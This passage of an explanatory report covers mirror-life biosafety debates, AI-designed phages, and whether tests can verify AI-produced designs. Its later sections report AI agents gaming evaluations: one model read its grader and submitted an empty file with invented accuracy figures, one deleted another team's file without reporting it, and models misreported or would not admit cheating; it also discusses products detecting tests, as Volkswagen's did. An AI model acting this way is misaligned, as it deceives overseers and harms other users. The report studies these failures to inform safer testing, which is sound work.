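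Slow growth would not necessarily save anyone, because a population spreads whenever births outpace deaths. If cells divide at a rate b and die at a rate m, both per day, a small population of N₀ cells becomes

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − m)t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary bacteria in a pond have a division rate b and a death rate m that are both 1 per day, and that predators and viruses account for 0.8 of m. A mirror version free of those enemies has m = 0.2. If poor food cuts its b to 0.3, the mirror population doubles every week, but if b falls to 0.15, the population halves every two weeks and dies out. The outcome depends on a small difference between two rates that nobody has measured.

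Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 incidents of human-caused exposure to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. The count is probably incomplete, and it doesn't give a rate per laboratory. But even if each laboratory had only a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an escape from containment, 100 laboratories working for 20 years would have an 86% chance of at least one.

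An escape would matter only if the bacterium survived it, and the first mirror bacteria would probably be fragile. Designers could also make them depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues reply that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone could deliberately remove it far more easily than create the organism. Deliberate removal seems to be their best point about containment, because better laboratories would not prevent misuse.

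The last premise is hard to dispute if the others hold. Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, though antibiotics normally rely on the patient's immune system to help clear an infection. Nobody could treat whole forests and oceans. But the premise is about a bacterium that has already established itself, and isn't evidence that one would.

### Doubts and replies

Some scientists think the warning came too early. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert said they took the threat "not at all" seriously because no one had come close to making mirror life. That is a reason not to hurry, but it isn't evidence about what the organism would do if someone made it.

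The most detailed dissent comes from Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, stresses that a mirror cell is far off, since researchers can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-reproducing cell from parts taken from living ones. Zhu also challenges the immune argument. The sugar chains in a bacterium, called glycans, vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA do, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than experiments with mirror proteins suggest. Finally, Zhu argues that if a danger this distant justifies a moratorium on basic research, so do many others in chemistry, physics and computer science.

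A modelling study challenges the premise about food. According to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, the study found that mirror microbes would need a steady supply of mirror nutrients or an entirely new way of feeding. Critics replied that the study may underestimate the risk, and that lower odds of the microbes surviving offer little comfort when the worst case is so bad. Experiments could help to settle whether the study underestimates the risk, but the concern about the worst case would apply even if the modellers were mostly right.

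CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reports that David Relman, another signatory, said his group had hoped to find a fatal flaw in its reasoning and could not. A failed search for a flaw is weaker evidence than a successful test, especially if the searchers share assumptions. Several later documents that support the warning are not independent of it. Cooper signed it, and so did Matthew Nicotra, a co-author of RAND's strategy. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which promotes discussion of the risk. These sources may agree because they share an error, as two simulators can, so their agreement adds less confidence than their number suggests.

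A poll suggests that people who work on biological safety are unsure how dangerous mirror life would be and whether to ban research aimed at creating it. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, report the results from a workshop with about 125 participants, many of them from university biosafety programmes or federal oversight. 36% said they didn't know how risky it would be to create mirror life, 34% said it would be very or extremely risky, and nobody chose "not risky at all". An immediate ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms was favoured by 27% and opposed by 31%, while 42% were unsure.

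Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Adamala and colleagues want compelling evidence of safety before anyone builds a mirror organism, while Zhu wants better evidence of danger before anyone restricts the research that might lead to one. One possible benefit of a mirror bacterium is manufacturing mirror molecules for drugs. These molecules last longer in the body because enzymes don't break them down. Participants at the British meeting heard that chemists can't yet make some promising ones in bulk, but the World Health Organization (WHO) expects improved chemistry to meet the need. If it does, building the organism would gain little, and even a small chance of a global disaster would be a good reason not to build it.

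### Why a staged test would not work

If a laboratory tried to proceed in steps anyway, the gentlest test would be to grow the cells in a sealed flask with suitable food. They should grow just like ordinary bacteria, since their chemistry is the same in mirror image. But like a reactor run at near-zero power, the test would leave out the conditions that matter most, in this case immune systems, predators and natural food. Exposing animals or soil to the bacterium would be far more informative, but would require the finished organism.

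Using small quantities also would not limit the danger the way low power does in a reactor, because operators can control a reactor's power but not the growth of bacteria that escape. If one cell escaped and its descendants divided once a day without dying, there would be about a billion of them in a month. Distance would give less protection than it did at BORAX-I, because animals, travellers and ocean currents can carry bacteria around the world.

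In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues conclude that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists. They write that the first success "might also mark the point at which containment and defense become impossible". Taken literally, this is a worst case. If the first strain were fragile and stayed in one flask, its makers could presumably kill it with heat. But others could still learn that it had worked and repeat the work without the safeguards.

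Some people might try to build mirror bacteria despite the warnings. Kalra and colleagues list people who reject the scientific concerns, think they can control the risk, or imagine mirror life would make a controllable weapon. A careful first laboratory would therefore not be enough to keep everyone safe.

### What proxy tests can show

The British meeting concluded that many of the risks will remain unknown unless mirror life comes into being. That may be true of the full risk, but scientists can study parts of it with proxy tests, which use safer substitutes for mirror bacteria. The table shows how much scientists can learn from each main kind.

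| Proxy test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Immune cells exposed to single mirror molecules | whether those molecules trigger a response | how a body would respond to a whole mirror cell |
| Patients with inherited immune disorders | how infections develop when one defence is missing | the effect of evading many defences in part |
| Ordinary bacteria given mirror nutrients | how well a mirror cell could feed | predators, immunity |
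| Simulated antibiotics and mirror targets | whether a drug would bind to its target | whether it would cure a patient |
| Ecological models | which rates of growth and death allow spread | the actual rates |

Results from the nutrient test should carry over to mirror bacteria unusually well, because reflecting a whole experiment in a mirror doesn't change its chemistry. An ordinary bacterium should therefore grow on mirror food exactly as its mirror twin would on ordinary food. Cooper and Sweere suggest using this symmetry to study how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild. The symmetry helps much less with immunity, because the reflected experiment would expose a mirror animal to an ordinary bacterium, and no mirror animals exist. The nutrient test is also limited because laboratory food is simpler than soil or blood.

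Immune tests on single molecules can provide stronger evidence against the danger than for it. If human immune cells reacted strongly to the mirror form of one common surface molecule, that would weaken the case that the bacterium could go unnoticed, though the immune system might still fail to kill it. If the cells ignored a dozen such molecules, they might still react to the next one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) that it should not be hard for a laboratory with funding to check whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria. The centre has listed questions that researchers could answer without bringing the organism closer to being built.

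One kind of proxy isn't enough to judge whether antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Simulations such as those in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that many of these drugs would bind poorly to mirror versions of their targets. Experiments on individual mirror proteins could check those predictions, but they couldn't show how an infected patient would respond.

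As in the pond example, ecological models can show what follows from a given growth rate, but the rate has to come from another source. A model will predict extinction if it assumes almost no usable food, and invasion if it assumes enough food and few enemies. Data from invasive species can help estimate the speed of spread, but no known invader has escaped so many of its natural enemies at once.

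Some research on the danger of mirror bacteria could help someone build them. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience calls this an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers want more evidence before they act, but gathering it may make the bacteria easier to build. Small mirror molecules that companies already develop as drugs add little to this risk, while larger and more complete sets of parts add more. Adamala and colleagues therefore say that no one should make mirror bacteria or their key precursors, even to study the risk or prepare defences.

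The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Zhu thinks it would probably speed up drug discovery drastically. Some scientists think nobody should ever build one. Fady would rather nobody did, but told Ireland he could accept its use outside cells if no one ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once many laboratories had the ribosome.

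### Bans, boundaries and evidence gates

Adamala and colleagues propose banning research that aims to create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would not add restrictions to research on other mirror molecules. The British meeting discussed limiting the length of mirror DNA, which officials could measure. But as RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out, there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

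Participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues describe suggested "evidence gates" for work between single molecules and whole organisms. These are scientific milestones, defined in advance, that would trigger a new review of risks and benefits before research continues. Zhu proposes a similar checkpoint when researchers first assemble an ordinary self-reproducing cell from biological parts. Zhu argues that governments would still have time to act at that point, because a mirror version would be much harder to build.

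An evidence gate resembles a hold point in a reactor's startup, but operators at a hold point have new measurements of the reactor's behaviour. When scientists reach a gate such as Zhu's, they learn that a mirror cell has become more feasible, not whether it would be dangerous. Reviewers will have little new evidence about harm unless others have run proxy tests in the meantime.

The gate also has to come early enough. Kalra and colleagues argue that adaptive governance (updating the rules as knowledge grows) gives little protection here, because there are few reliable early warning signs and laws and treaties take years. Zhu's plan works only if the time between building an ordinary synthetic cell and building a mirror one is longer than that delay, and nobody can be sure that it is. Banning the final step now and using gates for the intermediate work would avoid much of this risk. The workshop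 participants came close to that position when they agreed that attempts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed.

International bodies have mostly moved towards restraint. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that mirror life has few foreseeable benefits and could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but does not call for a ban. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 opinion article, calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

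In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on research that makes biological agents more dangerous. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. As of September no government had passed such a law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

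Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with other scientific powers, above all China, and to commit publicly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so. They consider secrecy unworkable, and also destabilising because a secret programme, or rumours of one, could start a race. Such a commitment would be easier to keep than many arms control commitments if all sides believed the organism would threaten them equally. A government that rejected the scientific concerns would have less reason to comply.

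### Viruses with genomes written by AI

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first working viruses with whole genomes written by an AI model. The model learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The viruses were phages modelled on a small, well-studied phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The team tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked.

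That is a success rate of about 5%, so the model was wrong about most of its designs. These errors hardly mattered, because a failed phage does nothing and a successful one kills laboratory bacteria. A phage can't be tested at reduced strength either, since it multiplies by itself once it finds a host. But biologists already had good reason to think that these phages could multiply only in certain bacteria, and the team used harmless strains. The corresponding barrier for a mirror bacterium would be a lack of usable food outside the laboratory, and scientists disagree about whether it exists.

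Biosecurity experts worry that the same approach could be applied to viruses that infect people. In the newsletter *The AI Mirror Apocalypse*, Geoffrey quotes Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, who also signed the mirror life warning, as saying that people can now compose viral genomes but lack the governance to do so safely. Inglesby fears new pathogens that existing countermeasures could not contain. Geoffrey goes further and claims that designers can now make viruses do almost anything they want, but 16 relatives of one simple phage are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

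The low success rate is only slightly reassuring. King and colleagues had to build and test hundreds of designs to find the ones that worked. Anyone who did the same with human viruses would create a new pathogen with every success, and might not know how dangerous it was until someone caught it. The American policy of July 2026 applies to federally funded plans to build such agents. It leaves purely computational design largely unrestricted, even when the design is for a new biological agent, though the White House is to convene a group to monitor how AI is used in biology.

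## Whether tests can settle the safety of designs made by AI

People often can't follow how an AI model arrived at a design. Optimists reply that people don't need to, because they can simulate, build and measure the design, and checking a design is usually much easier than inventing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Engineers may need years to write the software behind a large website, but anyone can quickly tell whether the site works.

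For a physical design, the argument rests on five assumptions:

1. People can state everything they require of the design.
2. The simulator is valid for designs like this one.
3. The search that produced the design did not favour errors in the check.
4. People can run the test without unacceptable harm.
5. The test would reveal faults that are rare, slow or hidden.

A reactor or a stent meets the five conditions only in part, whereas a sudoku meets them all because its rules are complete and a checker can look at every row, column and box.

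### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the argument when it is applied to the output that would matter most to him, an AI's plan for an act decisive enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argues that such a plan would rely on facts about the world that people don't know, so they could not work out its consequences beforehand, and that a plan they could fully follow would be too weak to succeed. He compares it to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study the drawing and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

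Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, considers this overconfident. In his experience, checking is far easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development. He thinks a graphics chip or a quantum computer, for example, is clearly easier to check than to build if people can run experiments on it. He expects a design and its manufacturing process to be easier to check than to invent too, but says he has less experience there. The difference between a finished machine and a design matters because nobody can experiment on a machine before it is built. The thirteenth-century reader could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air without knowing any thermodynamics, but would learn much less from the drawing.

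John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, thinks that people infer that checking is easier than solving from a biased sample. Computer scientists study a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. Outside that class, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth expects checking to be difficult wherever it must establish something about all possible inputs, and safety requirements often take that form. It is easy to see that a bridge is standing today, but much harder to show that it will stand in every combination of wind, traffic and temperature it will meet.

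Christiano answers that a customer can refuse the hard cases. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is taller by a millionth of an inch can ask for a taller pile instead of a better ruler. Wentworth replies that this helps little against a designer looking for cases that will fool the customer too. Christiano would then use other AI systems to look for flaws. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same proposal in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in a large program, but they can judge much more easily whether a bug is real once a second model has pointed it out.

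Both of Christiano's suggestions work for the steel rod. A customer can ask for 25 mm instead of the 18 mm that barely holds the load, and a reviewer who suspects buckling can propose a test that takes minutes. But the customer gives up the lightest designs, which may have been the reason for using an optimizer.

Christiano also argues that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result, not near certainty. That seems right for research papers and much software, where people can correct a mistake they find later. It is a poor standard for a design in which one undetected flaw could kill many people before anyone can correct it.

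### Requirements that nobody thought to state

Wentworth argues that much of the difficulty of checking lies in knowing which questions to ask. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces his disagreement with Christiano to how easy each of them thinks checking is, and uses household goods as examples. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop and hurt its owner's back a year later. An unsigned reply, *this is not a good characterization of Paul’s views*, disputes his account of Christiano, but the point about chairs does not depend on that account.

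Refrigerants provide a more serious example. Early refrigerators used gases that were poisonous or flammable. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a replacement, a chlorofluorocarbon, by inhaling it and breathing out over a candle, which went out. The new gas had passed the tests that people cared about at the time. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Repeating Midgley's demonstration would not have revealed this, because it didn't test for effects on ozone, and no one had thought to check for them.

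The best reply is that engineers build their lists of what to test from past failures. Stent makers know to check crimping, fatigue and corrosion, so a new stent of a familiar kind is unlikely to fail in a way nobody has considered. The reply weakens as designs become less familiar. Trial use can also reveal unlisted problems, but only if they appear soon enough and someone is looking where they appear. Chlorofluorocarbons were in use for more than 40 years before anyone identified the danger to the ozone layer.

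### Guarantees that depend on a world model

A simulator is most trustworthy for designs like those it was tested on, but people often turn to AI for designs unlike any they have. One proposal is to replace a sample of simulations with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee such as a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People could apply the same procedure to each design an AI proposes and build only those that pass.

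A proof covers every case in the model, including rare ones that sampling would miss. But it is only as accurate as the model. If the world model for the steel rod is the strength formula, a verifier can correctly prove that the 7.1 mm rod passes, although the real rod would buckle. The proof also does not stop an optimizer from exploiting errors in the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this problem. It says the world model doesn't have to be complete, but should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. Engineers can sometimes do this with very simple physics. For example, the mass of fuel in the early fusion targets set a firm limit on the energy they could release, however wrong the simulators were, but nobody has a comparable limit for how far a mirror bacterium could spread.

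Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He also thinks that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. The fuel limit shows that some useful guarantees don't require a detailed model or measurements. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a living organism or a machine used among people, where no simple quantity limits the harm.

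In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepts formal proof as one of several safety methods but warns against claiming too much for it. He doubts that explicitly written software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, formal proofs will leave out much of what people want from AI.

Progress since 2024 has been mostly in the tools for building such models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues more optimistically that agents can learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites research in which the error from simplifying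 the world could be measured. But an error measured under one set of conditions may differ under another, as the Columbia engineers' damage formula shows.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review from October that cites 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors in what it observes, remembers or plans can also lead to unsafe decisions. For a new reactor or organism, a guarantee of safety still seems to be a research goal.

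### Volkswagen and a designer that knows the test

The optimizer's curse can occur even when the designer knows nothing about the test. A designer who knows how the test works can cause a worse problem by making a product that behaves well only during tests.

Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. The cars' software compared the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure with the values expected in the official test. If they matched, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it reduced them and gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

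The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. In 2013 the university's researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them in ordinary conditions. A Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test on rollers, so the laboratory's instruments were not at fault.

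Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its American cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars on the road and in the laboratory, where it repeated one part of the standard test instead of following the usual sequence. Emissions rose as the test went on. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that the cars could recognise the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

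More tests of the same kind will not expose a fault that the designer has deliberately kept out of the test conditions. Suppose a fault appears in 10% of the conditions a product meets in use. If the fault is an accident, tests in 30 randomly chosen conditions have a 96% chance of revealing it. If the designer knows which 30 conditions the testers will use and confines the fault to the others, the chance is zero, however often the testers repeat the tests. The testers can restore the 96% chance by choosing the conditions at random after the design is final, as long as the product can't detect that it is being tested.

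A second simulator gives less protection if the designer knows or can guess which program it is, because the designer can then look for a design that passes both simulators. Keeping the choice secret helps, but an AI model that has learned from the engineering literature may still guess correctly, because many firms use the same few commercial programs.

A plain steel rod has no sensors, so it can't detect that it is being tested. But a designer who knows that the testers will use only short rods could choose a shape that passes their tests and fails at full length. Products that contain software could detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

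### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier AI systems usually stumbled on such tricks while trying actions at random, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then deliberately take a forbidden route. A language model that designs a machine may therefore be able to exploit a test deliberately, which most of the optimizers that designed the wings and circuits in the earlier cases could not do.

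Cheating rates differ widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

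The rate of cheating also depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, its rate was 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was still the lowest rate on the benchmark, where Grok's was 78%. A model's rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how often it would cheat on other kinds of work.

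*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied how models cheat by giving 13 older models tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs, with shortcuts within reach. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek's model had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the program that would check its work and noticed that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, and passed. An engineering agent that runs its own simulations and reports the results could cheat in much the same way.

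In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, often presenting the trick as legitimate problem-solving. The DeepSeek model described its invented figures as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

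Limiting the agent's access is more effective. When Thaman closed off shortcuts, for instance by removing files that contained answers, the cheating rate fell by 88% and the agents succeeded at their tasks as often as before. Similarly, the agent in the stent study could change only the stent's shape. However, models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Designing a new machine is hard, so a low cheating rate on routine work may not carry over to it.

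Neither Gray Swan's scenarios nor Thaman's tasks measure cheating in physical design. The nearest example in IT Brew's report is an agent that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Records of ordinary work also cover only software. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Code is easier to test than most machines, so engineers have little reason to assume the rate would be lower for design work.

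### Tests too dangerous to run

Yudkowsky argues that some problems with a highly capable AI will first appear when it is already dangerous, so tests at safe levels of capability can't reveal them. People can try to reproduce these problems in a weaker system, but this helps only if they guess correctly which problems will arise. The argument is about AI systems themselves, but it applies in much the same way to the first mirror bacterium.

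Engineers can test most machines safely. They can bench test a rod, fly a wing without passengers and start a reactor at near-zero power. People can also require a safe sequence of tests when they order a design, and reject any design that doesn't allow one, much as Christiano's customer rejects the barely adequate pile of sand. That rule might exclude some useful designs, and it works only if everyone able to build the dangerous ones follows it.

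### Rare faults and the 3/n rule

Even a safe and honest test may be too short to find a rare fault. Suppose that a product fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a design passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. A test bench running one trial a minute, day and night, would take almost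 six years to complete them. If the product failed once, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials in all, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

The rule also applies to tests of AI models. Thaman ran each model on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks. If these count as 75 independent trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 4%. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to 0% because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent that proposed 1,000 designs and cheated on 0.8% of them would produce about eight dishonest results.

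The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. This assumption fails for faults that develop slowly, since testing 1,000 stents for a day doesn't show what happens to one of them after a year. Testers can speed up wear with heat or heavier loads, but then they need a model of how these affect wear.

Engineers rarely run three million trials, because they can use other knowledge to reduce the number needed. The table compares three ways to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million.

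| Method | Tests | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count failures | about 3,000,000 | the trials resemble real use |
| Measure strength and leave a margin | about 30 | strengths follow a known distribution |
| Test two parts that back each other up | about 6,000 | the parts fail independently |

The second method measures how much load each item can take, instead of recording only whether it survived. Suppose testers load 30 rods, each a little under 21 mm thick, until they buckle. The rods fail at 18 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kN, and the load in use is 10 kN, so the margin is 8 standard deviations. With only 30 rods, the true spread could plausibly be 28% larger than the measured one, which would reduce the margin to about 6. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the chance that a rod fails in use is still below one in a billion.

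That assumption may be wrong in the cases that matter. If one rod in a thousand has a deep crack, a sample of 30 has a 97% chance of containing no cracked rods, in which case the measured strengths won't reveal the problem. Engineers who know that cracks weaken rods can inspect every rod, or load each one to 12 kN before selling it. To choose the right inspection, they need to know what weakens the rods.

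The third method uses tests of parts. Suppose that a tank is safe as long as at least one of two relief valves opens. About 3,000 trials of each valve without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand per valve. If the valves fail independently, both fail at most one time in a million. But if only 1% of one valve's failures have a cause that also stops the other, such as dirt in both, the joint rate is about ten times as high. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even separately written programs did not fail independently.

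Knowing the mechanism by which a design fails also lets engineers replace many tests with one. Euler's formula shows that a longer rod of the same thickness always buckles at a lower load, so testing the longest rod covers every shorter one. Similarly, if a second AI system names the exact condition in which a design will fail, one test can replace millions of random trials, as long as people can create that condition safely.

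People don't need to know how an AI arrived at a design, but to show that the design's failure rate is very low, they usually need to know why it works. An AI system could supply that explanation, and engineers could test each part of it. Thompson had no such explanation for his evolved circuit, so he had to retest it for each new location and temperature.
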